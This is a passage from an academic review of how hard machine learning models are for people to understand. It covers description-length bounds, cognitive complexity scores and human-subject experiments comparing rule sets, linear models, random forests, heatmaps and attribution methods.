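- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed program could calculate the probability of every output from it.

Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with shortness. A short explanation may still be unclear, but a person cannot use one that is too long to read. Apart from some small terms, their result is

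average surprise + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output

with everything in bits. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the system gives to the correct output, so a good system has a low value. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input.

The reasoning resembles file compression. A completely faithful explanation shows how probable each output is, so it allows a code that gives probable outputs short names. The length of the correct output's name, in bits, is about equal to the output's surprise. A computer could reconstruct the correct output from the input, the explanation and this name, so the explanation and the name together can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input.

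For example, suppose that correct replies take 10,000 bits on average and the system's surprise is 2,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation of how it responds to one input then needs about 8,000 bits, or around 1,100 characters, which a person could read in about a minute. The conflict becomes a serious obstacle only when the numbers are much larger.

Suzuki and Wang think they are. They note that a model's parameters, together with the code that runs it, are already a completely faithful explanation. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, can read about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, has 16 billion bits. But this is the length of one description, and a shorter one might exist. Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity on the right-hand side for a practical task. They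 argue that it is high because text generation worked poorly until large language models arrived.

The theorem barely constrains explanations of yes-or-no decisions. A loan decision takes one bit to specify, so the right-hand side is tiny and even the shortest explanation can satisfy the inequality. The theorem also sets no limit on the time needed to get from an explanation to an output, so a few lines of code that would take a century to run could count as a short and completely faithful explanation.

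Its most important limit is that it covers only completely faithful explanations, and gives no bound for one that is right 99% of the time. Suzuki and Wang cite results from 2024 on particular forms of explanation. Bressan and colleagues studied the trade-off between an explanatory tree's height and how closely it approximates the model. Frost and colleagues studied trade-offs for decision lists, in which the first rule that applies determines the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved limits on feature attribution. Suzuki and Wang object that the tree and list results do not directly cover systems with random outputs, or explanations that save space by defining a part once and reusing it.

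They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. The theorem supports giving up the last fraction of accuracy when a task is complex enough, but it does not help decide how large that fraction should be.

### Estimates of human effort

Some measures start from what a person can keep in mind. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, use cognitive load theory to calculate a "cognitive complexity" score for an algorithm and a group of users. They draw the algorithm as a graph of operations, such as additions, and merge any operations that the users already know as a single idea. The load of each operation is

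conditions to keep in mind + operations that feed directly into it + 1

and the score is the sum of e^load over all the operations, where e is about 2.72. They chose an exponential because working memory copes much worse as more elements interact.

Their example is a shop's total revenue, calculated from lists of prices and quantities. Someone who knows only multiplication and addition needs both operations. Multiplication has a load of 1, and addition has a load of 2 because it uses the results of the multiplication, so the score is e + e², or about 10.1. Someone who knows the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, needs only that one operation, so the score is e, or about 2.7. Counting only items that cost more than $10 adds a condition to every operation, and counting only those that also sold more than 100 units adds another.

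| Items included | Score for people who know addition and multiplication | Score for people who know the dot product |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| Price over $10 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
| Price over $10, more than 100 sold | 74.7 | 20.1 |

A longer list does not raise the score, because someone who understands the idea does not need to go through it a thousand times. Lalor and Guo also score two recommender systems. One predicts a person's rating of a film from average ratings and scores 172 for both expert and less expert users. The other looks for people with similar tastes and scores 259 for experts and 360 for less expert users.

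The score is meant to capture intrinsic difficulty, and it usefully specifies the audience. But it applies to a particular procedure, and two procedures can produce the same decisions. The three-of-five rule would score lower as a single count than as ten separate rules, so the score includes some difficulty that a better formulation would remove.

The exponential also affects which algorithm counts as simpler. One operation with a load of 4 scores 54.6, and five operations with a load of 2 score 36.9 in total. If the base were 2 instead of e, the scores would be 16 and 20, and the order would reverse. Lalor and Guo allow for other functions but report no data from people that would favour one. Their evidence is that the scores agree with the accepted view of the two recommenders. (The next section covers experiments that test operation counts on people.)

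Neural networks raise a more basic problem. An expert knows matrix multiplication, adding lists and replacing negative numbers with zero as single ideas. A ten-layer network needs these three operations in each layer. If the parameters count as data, as the ratings do in the recommender example, even a network with a billion parameters scores about 217, less than the 259 for the similar-tastes recommender. The expert understands how to run such a network, but the score does not reflect that she cannot predict what it will do.

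### Measures of charts and scores

One can also measure the explanation instead of the algorithm. COGAM, which Abdul and colleagues published in 2020, does this for line charts. According to Lalor and Guo, it counts the visual chunks in a chart of the model to estimate the cognitive load of reading it. In a chart of how income affects approval, a straight line might be one chunk, and a line that rises, levels off and falls might be three. The extra chunks could reflect the model's real behaviour, or they could be small wiggles that a smoother chart could omit with little loss of faithfulness. A chunk count therefore combines the intrinsic and extrinsic difficulty of reading one chart. To isolate the extrinsic part, a researcher would have to compare chunk counts across several equally faithful charts of the same model.

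Entropy is a similar measure for feature attributions, and it shows how evenly the total attribution is spread across features. Each feature's share pᵢ is the absolute value of its score divided by the sum of all the absolute values, and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 if one feature has all the influence, about 0.85 bits for shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, and 2 bits for four equal shares. When entropy is low, a reader can concentrate on a few features.

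The entropy of attribution scores can make a model seem harder or easier to explain than it is. If a model approves anyone who meets at least twenty of forty conditions, an attribution method may score all forty equally. The entropy is then 5.3 bits, the highest possible for forty features, although one sentence can describe the model. Conversely, the loan model whose treatment of debt depends on length of service has an entropy near 0, because its explanation shows a single large bar for debt. An attribution method could also produce a low entropy by wrongly giving all the influence to one feature. Entropy measures at most how much there is to read in one explanation, so it belongs with extrinsic difficulty.

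### The cognitive window

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) ran tests with people to measure how much an explanation helps or harms learning. They worked with programs that learn rules from examples. The explanatory effect of a set of rules is the accuracy of people who study an explanation based on them, minus the accuracy of people who learn from the examples alone. A negative value means people would have done better without the explanation.

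They conjecture that rules help only within a "cognitive window", which has a limit on learning and a limit on use. The limit on learning comes from the idea that people search through possible rules as they learn. Ai and colleagues calculate the number of possibilities as

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where n is the number of rules, p the number of concepts that can appear in them, m the number of templates for a rule and j the largest number of conditions in a template. With 5 concepts, 4 templates and up to 2 conditions, there are 500 possibilities for one rule, 250,000 for two and 125 million for three. If the space exceeds what a group of people can manage, Ai and colleagues expect the explanation to do harm.

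The limit on use concerns the mental work of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by listing every expression that a computer evaluates as it runs the rules and counting the symbols. A noughts-and-crosses board, for example, counts as 10 symbols, 1 for the board and 1 for each of its nine squares. If applying the rules takes at least as much work as applying a solution that uses only the most basic concepts, Ai and colleagues expect no benefit from the rules.

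Two of their programs for noughts and crosses show how much the wording of a strategy can matter. The rules from MIGO, the earlier program, use only legal moves and finished wins, so a player applying them has to look ahead to the opponent's replies. MIPlain adds the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. Both sets of rules pick winning moves, but the extra concept makes MIPlain's easier to apply, because the player can look at the board and count pairs instead of looking ahead.

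Many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so Ai and colleagues also disguised the game as the Island Game. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource, and every position corresponds to one in the original. Participants chose the best move in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then chose again in 15 rotated or mirrored versions of the first set. Depending on the position, they could win in one, two or three moves. During training, everyone chose between two moves and found out which was right. One group also saw text and pictures generated from MIPlain's rules.

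Compared with people who learned alone, those who saw explanations within the window did significantly better and those who saw explanations outside it did significantly worse, so even an accurate explanation can be worse than none.

The experiment gives less support to the window as a predictor of difficulty. The limit on learning depends on how many rules participants can take in. Ai and colleagues test it with rules that participants cannot fully recall, so a designer could not easily calculate the limit beforehand. They also measure accuracy by whether participants find the winning move, so the results include the difficulty of the task itself. The limit on learning is closer to intrinsic difficulty, since the difficulty grows with the size of the strategy. The limit on use is partly extrinsic, because a better choice of concepts can reduce the mental effort needed to use the same strategy.

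### Why formal cost and human effort differ

The theories based on computation and description length share a weakness, because something can be easy for a computer, or short in a formal language, and still be hard for a person. For example, a computer can answer the minimum-change question almost instantly for a perceptron with 10,000 unequal weights, but no one could keep that perceptron in mind. The camera network shows the reverse for computation. Its rule, "Accept if every road has a camera at one end", is easy to understand, and anyone can apply it to a small map, although its minimum-change question is intractable in general.

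Description length fails in a similar way. Suppose a bank's model scrambles each application number with a standard encryption formula and approves the application if the result is even. The program is short, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but a loan officer who understood it perfectly still could not predict a decision without a computer. To make a model easy to explain, a description must be quick to apply as well as short, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores the time a program takes to run. The symbol count used by Ai and colleagues at least includes the work of applying the description.

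What people already know matters just as much. A program that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs may need millions of bits, but "it recognises cats" is a good first explanation for a person who already has the concept, because she can predict most of the outputs from it. Her concepts shorten the explanation in the same way that a large library shortens a program in a formal language. The outputs she would still predict wrongly may be much harder to explain, since the model could rely on something that has no everyday name, such as a texture in the fur. Lalor and Guo's score adjusts for prior knowledge, but only if someone has listed what the users know, which is easier for arithmetic than for recognising cats.

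These measures can still help a researcher choose models for an experiment. If participants take longer and make more errors as the score rises, while the form of explanation stays fixed, the score is useful for that audience. If two models with the same score differ greatly in how hard they are for participants to understand, the score omits something that matters to people.

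## Experiments that change the model

If the measures in the previous section reflect real difficulty, people should struggle more as a model gains rules, concepts or operations. Several research groups have tested this by making a model more complex while keeping the form of explanation roughly the same. Most show participants the model itself, as a list of rules, a formula or a diagram, so the explanation is completely faithful. Any extra time or mistakes must then come from the larger model or from its longer description.

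### Rules about aliens

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules that a reader can consult in any order. The rules described the tastes of imaginary aliens, so participants could not answer from what they already knew. One rule might be that an alien wants vegetables or grains when it is calm and the weather is sunny. A second version, with higher stakes, used rules with the same logic to match the aliens' symptoms to medicines.

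Participants kept the rules in front of them and did three tasks: choosing a recommendation that followed from the rules (simulation), checking a suggested one (verification), and deciding whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien were different (the counterfactual task). The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied one kind of complexity at a time:

- **Length:** 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 items in each recommendation.
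- **New concepts:** 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules. Half of the rule sets gave each combination a name and defined it separately, and the other half wrote it out in full each time.
- **Repetition:** the facts about the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

Three kinds of complexity in two versions made six experiments, each with 150 people recruited online. Lage and colleagues kept only those who passed a set of practice questions and did not stop for long on any question, which left 367 of the 900. Each change added the following number of seconds per question, counting only correct answers:

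| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds, and going from two rules to ten added about 10. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of length is less certain than the effect of concepts, because it was significant in only one version after a correction for the number of tests. (The paper's text identifies this as the recipe version, but its p-values indicate the medicine version.) The three kinds of complexity ranked similarly across versions and tasks, although counterfactual questions took longer than simulation and produced more mistakes.

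None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think participants stayed accurate by taking longer. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have concluded that complexity made no difference.

Cognitive load theory may explain why adding a concept slows people down more than adding a rule. A reader can skip a rule that does not apply, but a concept feeds into other rules, so the reader has to work it out and remember the result. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the technical report on the same experiments, adds that participants needed every concept to reach the answer. The difference therefore partly reflects the test's design. If the questions had also required people to use all ten rules, each extra rule would probably have added more than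 a second to the response time.

Unexpectedly, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules wrote each combination out in full than when they used a name with a separate definition. Since the concepts were the same, this difference is extrinsic, and it is larger than the time added by an extra concept. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, the idea of a pair made a strategy easier to apply. The aliens' concepts were unfamiliar and each name appeared only twice, so participants had to look up a definition and gained little from it. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether names help when concepts are more familiar or recur more often.

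### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested linear models that predict the selling prices of New York apartments. In the first of four experiments, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

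After practising on ten apartments, the groups with a model worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The group that saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed predictions more accurately than the other groups. The result was the same for 750 new participants when the researchers cut the prices to typical American levels.

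In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worse at guessing its predictions than the other groups, including those who saw no weights. The practice apartments may have given people who saw no weights a rough sense of the prices the model predicted, while people who saw eight weights may have struggled with the arithmetic.

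In the main comparison, the extra difficulty of the eight-feature model over the two-feature one was extrinsic, because a shorter explanation would have removed it. The researchers deliberately made the two models agree. They gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights in both, and they chose apartments on which the other six features made no difference once they had rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000. Someone with the eight-feature model could have ignored six of the weights and still guessed every one of those predictions correctly. On an ordinary sample, the other six features would sometimes change the prediction, and some of the difficulty would be intrinsic.

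The last apartment tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted $1.5 million, which was far too much. The weights showed the cause of the mistake, but people who could see them stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. The group that saw the two-feature model's weights was best at predicting the model but not better at correcting it, and gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

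This effect also depended on presentation. It appeared again in the second experiment, but not in the third, where people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. In the fourth, where people didn't have to guess the model's prediction, those who could see the model's weights again corrected its mistake less, unless a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail may have distracted people from the apartment. If so, a one-line warning was enough to remove that extrinsic difficulty.

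### Counting operations

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, looked for a measure that would work across different types of model. They counted the operations, such as comparisons and multiplications, that a program performs to turn an input into an output. In their example decision tree, an input takes 17 operations if it reaches an answer at a depth of five, and 32 at a depth of ten.

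They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and reported that they had really tried. Each person received a decision tree, a very small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear model that turns its total into a probability. The models used artificial data with two to five features. Participants worked out each model's output for one input, then judged what it would be after a small change to that input. The percentages of correct answers were:

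| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question, and people did not do significantly better than that on changed inputs to the neural network.

People took longer when a model needed more operations, and some spent more than half an hour on a single network. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, since accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for trees. The neural networks all needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the results do not show whether the number of operations or something else made the networks harder. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, but no other model in the study needed that many.

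Slack and colleagues write in a shorter workshop paper that they wanted to vary the type of model and keep other influences fixed, including how they represented the model. They only partly succeeded, because participants saw the tree as a diagram and the logistic regression as a worksheet with blanks for each step of the arithmetic. The network used similar worksheets, with a page for each layer. The gap between the logistic regression and the network on the original inputs was only four points and not significant. Some of the tree's larger advantage may come from the diagram, or simply from the absence of multiplication.

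The three models may also have behaved almost identically. Slack and colleagues chose data so simple that every type of model could classify the test cases perfectly, and they drew the original inputs from those test cases. Models that classify the same cases perfectly must agree on them, so a participant could have found the network's output by following the tree trained on the same data. The difference between 77% and 60% therefore reflects how much harder the network's procedure is to carry out than the tree's, although both reach the same decisions. Because the tree is a good explanation of what the network does on these cases, much of the network's extra difficulty was extrinsic.

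### Longer models are longer texts

When people are given the model itself as the explanation, a larger model also gives them more to read. The extra reading is part of the intrinsic difficulty only if no shorter explanation covers the same decisions. Shorter explanations existed for the apartments and the artificial data, but participants did not see them.

Parts of these experiments changed the complexity with little or no change to the text. Lage and colleagues varied repetition while keeping six rules with three items in each recommendation, and found no reliable effect. But repetition is a mild kind of complexity that mainly gives people more places to look. The trees in Slack and colleagues' study are more informative because two inputs can follow paths of different lengths through the same diagram. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, which suggests that extra steps cause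 mistakes even when the page stays the same. But the researchers combined results from several trees, so larger diagrams may explain some of the fall.

A stricter test would keep the length fixed and make the parts of the model depend on each other more. Suppose a bank writes two loan models, each with six rules and the same number of words. An officer can apply each rule in the first model separately, while each rule in the second uses the result of the one before. If officers take longer with the second model, the amount of text cannot be the reason.

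Even this test would not fully isolate intrinsic difficulty, because a six-rule explanation may suit one model better than the other. Suppose officers need 12 minutes to learn the first model from its rules and 15 minutes to learn the second. Someone then draws a diagram that teaches the second model in 8 minutes, while no diagram teaches the first in less than 12. The second model, which seemed harder, is now easier to explain. The time measured with one form of explanation is only an upper bound on a model's intrinsic difficulty, so comparing these times can rank two models in the wrong order.

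### Black-box models in schools and housing

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no clear advantage for models that researchers usually call interpretable. They trained models for two real policy problems. The first was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The second was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Each problem had 168 participants who worked in a relevant field, education for the first and property rental and leasing for the second.

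The black-box model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The interpretable models were a single decision tree and a linear regression. Each participant worked with one black-box and one interpretable model. Everyone read a description of the system and saw how important each feature was overall. With the interpretable model, participants also saw its tree diagram or its formula. With the random forest, some also saw a chart from SHAP, a feature-attribution method that divides a prediction among the features, and the rest saw nothing more. For each model, participants predicted the output for one student or house and identified the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

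The two categories did not differ significantly on either task, though individual models did. People were best at predicting the random forest's output, without SHAP in the school study and with SHAP in the housing study. They were worst at naming the most important feature when they had the decision tree. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

Bell and colleagues suggest two reasons, one of which is that more information can confuse people. About a third of participants gave ratings that put them in the confused group, and in the school study these people predicted much less accurately, except when they had the random forest without SHAP. Only 14 of the 69 people who saw that version were in the confused group, compared with 41 of the 77 who saw the linear formula. This explanation fits the poor results with eight visible weights in the apartment study. However, participants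 rated their confusion after the tasks, so some may have felt confused because they found the questions hard, regardless of how much information they saw.

They also suggest that the usual displays of interpretable models have weaknesses. Many people assumed that the feature at the top of the tree, or one at the end of a branch, was the most important, even though the instructions had shown them otherwise. The linear formula describes the model as a whole, which may be why it did little to help people predict a single case. Both suggestions concern extrinsic difficulty. A clearer tree diagram might have reversed the result, so the study does not show that a random forest is as easy to explain as a tree when each has its best explanation.

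The lack of a significant difference is also only weak evidence that the categories are equal. Each category had 160 answers per task in each study, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Bell and colleagues concede that the question in the second task misled some people. Participants saw a particular student or house but were asked about the model overall, and some named the feature that mattered most for that student or house.

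Prior knowledge may explain much of the conflict with Slack and colleagues. A teacher who reads that a student has already failed several classes can guess that the model will predict another failure. The models in the study were correct about 82% to 89% of the time, so such guesses would often match the output, as with the film reviews in Hase and Bansal's study. The study had no control condition to show how often they did. Slack and colleagues labelled their features with letters, so participants had to get the answer from the model.

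The studies also required different kinds of understanding. Slack and colleagues gave participants every number they needed to run each model, but nobody could work through a random forest by hand from a list of important features. Bell and colleagues write that people may understand what a system does without understanding how it works. A forest with many trees can therefore have low intrinsic difficulty at a modest accuracy if its decisions mostly follow a few familiar signs of trouble at school.

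### Hard cases

Some of a model's decisions may be harder to explain than others. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) studied a related question using sentences with a missing word and two possible answers. They measured each sentence's difficulty by the average probability that RoBERTa, a language model, gave to the correct answer during training. They then collected explanations from people for the 500 easiest sentences, the 500 hardest and 100 of medium difficulty. GPT-3 explained 100 easy and 100 hard sentences set aside for testing.

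The explanations were general rules, such as "if X has a high-paying job, X can afford expensive things". Other people compared each human explanation with GPT-3's, judging which better supported the correct answer and which would better apply to similar cases. For easy sentences, they judged that the two supported the answer about equally well, but they chose the human explanation more often, by 20 percentage points, for applying to similar cases. For difficult sentences, they favored the human explanations by 40 points for supporting the answer and by 38 for applying to similar cases. In one difficult example, a woman wonders how a ball broke a window, because one of the two was hard, and the task is to say which. The correct answer is the window, since a hard window should not break easily. GPT-3 wrote that a hard object is likely to break a softer one, which supports the wrong answer,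 the ball.

People also had trouble with the hard sentences, and raters judged only about two-thirds of their explanations general enough. The size of GPT-3's deficit is specific to a model from 2022, but the human result suggests that some cases are hard for any writer to explain.

This is only indirect evidence about intrinsic difficulty, because both the people and GPT-3 knew the correct answer and explained why it was correct, not why a model had given a particular output. Saha and colleagues note that they assessed how acceptable people found the explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful to a model's decisions. The difficulty of choosing the right word is closer to task difficulty. The raters also judged the explanations without using them to predict anything.

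Experiments that make a model or its test cases harder may also make the explanations worse, which raises extrinsic difficulty along with whatever the researcher meant to change. Checking that the explanations keep the same form and fluency would not catch this, because in the study GPT-3's explanations of hard cases were as grammatical as those of easy ones. When people misjudge a model mainly on its hardest cases, a researcher should check whether the explanations of those cases are worse before attributing the errors to the model.

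## Experiments that change the explanation and keep the model

An experimenter who keeps the model fixed and changes only its explanation can observe extrinsic difficulty more directly. Two explanations of the same model share its intrinsic difficulty, so it cancels out of a comparison between the times D(M, E) that people need with each:

extrinsic difficulty of E₁ − extrinsic difficulty of E₂ = D(M, E₁) − D(M, E₂)

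If loan officers need 25 minutes to understand the model with the bank's bar chart and 14 with a table, the chart adds 11 more minutes of extrinsic difficulty than the table does, however complicated the model is. The experiment doesn't show how much extrinsic difficulty the table adds, because someone may find a better explanation.

### Five methods for reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on film reviews and income data. Four of them gave people different information about the same network, while the fifth, Prototype, explained a network of its own. LIME listed five features with their weights. Anchor gave a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network would very probably make the same prediction. Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that eventually reversed the prediction. Composite combined explanations from all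 the other methods.

In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, put them away, and predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case with its correct label and the model's prediction, then predicted what the model would do with an edited version. Half of the edits changed the prediction. In the second round, students also saw an explanation of the original prediction.

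The table shows the change in accuracy between rounds, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two result columns and the last two group the same answers in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
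| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |

Only two of the twenty changes, LIME on incomes and Prototype in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. About one in twenty would be significant by chance alone, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

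The evidence that one method beats another is even weaker. The widest gap in the table is about 11 points, between LIME and Composite on incomes. If we treat the two groups as independent and combine their margins of error, the difference is roughly 11 ± 14 points, so the study was too small to establish that the gap is real. If it is real, it is an example of extrinsic difficulty, because Composite included LIME's explanations and the additional material must have cancelled their benefit.

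Practice may also account for some of the improvement, since everyone did the round without explanations first. By the second round of the forward test, the students had studied the same examples twice, but Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations alone. Practice matters less for comparisons between methods, because every group had the same amount.

Some students said that during the forward test they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. That difficulty comes from the test procedure and may have hidden the benefits of some explanations. Prototype helped only in the counterfactual test, and Hase and Bansal suggest that its explanations may be useful only when people can see them beside the question.

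### Heatmaps for three image models

Colin and colleagues avoided both problems by assigning different people to each condition and letting them look back at earlier examples during the test. There were about thirty people per condition for each set of images. Each person went through three sessions, with five training images and seven test images in each. The utility score, the ratio of accuracy with heatmaps to accuracy without them, combines the three sessions by taking the area under the curve, so it loses some information about how fast people learned. On the husky model, they correctly predicted the following percentages of its decisions:

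| Heatmaps seen in training | After 5 images | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Unrelated to the model | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| Saliency | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Gradient-Input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| GradCAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

These figures give a rough measure of D(M, E) in training images instead of minutes. To reach 70% accuracy, people needed five images with GradCAM or Occlusion, ten with SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and fifteen with Saliency. People with Gradient-Input or no heatmap never reached 70%. Since the model was the same for everyone, the extra images are extrinsic difficulty. The counts are uncertain because each percentage comes from only about 200 answers, and people with Saliency were less than half a percentage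 point short of 70% after ten images.

The methods ranked differently on the leaves. Saliency was one of the two least useful methods for the huskies, with a utility of 1.06, but it tied with SmoothGrad as the most useful for the leaves, at 1.13. Utility also varied less between methods for the leaves, from 1.05 to 1.13, compared with 1.06 to 1.34 for the huskies. SmoothGrad was the only method that did significantly better than no heatmap on both.

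No method helped on the third set of images, which showed kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues chose this pair because a standard network often confuses the two, which let them use equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. They considered three reasons for the failure.

The researchers checked whether the heatmaps were faithful to the model by removing the pixels that each one marked as most important and measuring how far the model's score fell. Faithfulness measured this way did not explain the failure on the foxes. On the other two image sets, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

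The heatmaps might also have been too complex. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity from how well a standard image format could compress each heatmap. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but the fox heatmaps were not noticeably more complex than the others.

The researchers favour a third reason: a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which features of that part matter. The location was enough to explain the husky model, which relied on the background. But if the heatmap highlights a fox's ears, a person still doesn't know whether the model responds to their length, their width or the shape of the tips. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more alike. The regions were very similar for the foxes.

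This account is plausible, but it relies heavily on differences between three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways. It also does not establish whether people's difficulty was extrinsic or intrinsic. The difficulty was extrinsic if a sentence about ear shape would have let them predict the network's decisions, and intrinsic if the network's mistakes on foxes follow no pattern that anyone can describe briefly. Comparing the six methods cannot show which it was, because they all leave out the same information.

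### When the model defies expectations

People's beliefs about the task can also change which method looks better. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested two attribution methods on models that answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. The plain gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. Integrated gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The study highlighted each method's highest-scoring words in the same way.

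One of the models had learned to answer questions normally. The researchers trained the other to find the last word of the question and return its first occurrence in the passage. Asked when someone first recorded a name, for instance, it might answer "recorded". Participants marked the words that they expected the model to return, then saw its actual answer. Some passages included a distracting sentence of a kind known to mislead models but not people. The researchers collected about 4,300 answers from 123 people and discarded each person's first fifteen as practice. The remaining answers matched the model's this often:

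| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Normal model, distracting sentences | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Last-word model | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Last-word model, distracting sentences | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Without highlights, people who were supposed to predict the last-word model's answer instead gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time. They kept doing this even though they saw the model's strange answers after every question.

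Integrated gradients did better on the normal model and plain gradients on the last-word model. A researcher who had tested only the normal model, as most do, would have recommended integrated gradients. The reversal is not certain, because González and colleagues report that plain gradients' lead of up to 11 points on the last-word model is significant, but don't say this of integrated gradients' 5-point lead on the normal model. On the last-word model without distractions, people with integrated gradients also spent 17 seconds per question, compared with 33 for people with plain gradients, so they may have been less accurate because they hurried.

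Participants could see the highlights while they answered. González and colleagues justify this by arguing that people could not learn enough from a few examples to answer without them. But people may have picked an answer from the highlighted words without learning the model's rule, so the test partly measures how well each method marks the answer.

The difference was larger in their second experiment. Forty-eight people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better in practice. When choosing between the normal model and the last-word model, they were right 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, which is not a significant difference. When the alternative was an ordinary but weaker model, they were right 85% of the time with plain gradients and 52% with integrated gradients, about the rate expected from guessing.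 Half of the comments on integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues note that those words may reflect the model's reasoning more faithfully, and that an engineer might make better use of them.

### Differences in content

The two gradient methods used the same kind of highlighting but marked different words, while the methods in Hase and Bansal's study differed in both appearance and content. When people predict better with one method than another, its explanations may be easier to read, contain more of the information people need, or be more accurate. All three differences are extrinsic, but only ease of reading is purely a matter of usability. Improving an explanation's layout doesn't add information that the method leaves out.

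In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the network rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict the network's rating after an edit that changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and made two other substitutions. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the network would very probably rate similar reviews containing that word as positive. This explanation gives no information about reviews without the word, so changing its colour or layout could not have helped. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 students correctly predicted that the rating would become negative.

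*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most feature attribution methods do not calculate what would happen if someone changed a feature. A loan applicant who sees that debt contributed −0.3 to her score cannot be sure that paying it off would get her approved. If a counterfactual test compares attribution with a method that lists the changes needed for a different outcome, the second method has an advantage unrelated to how easy it is to read.

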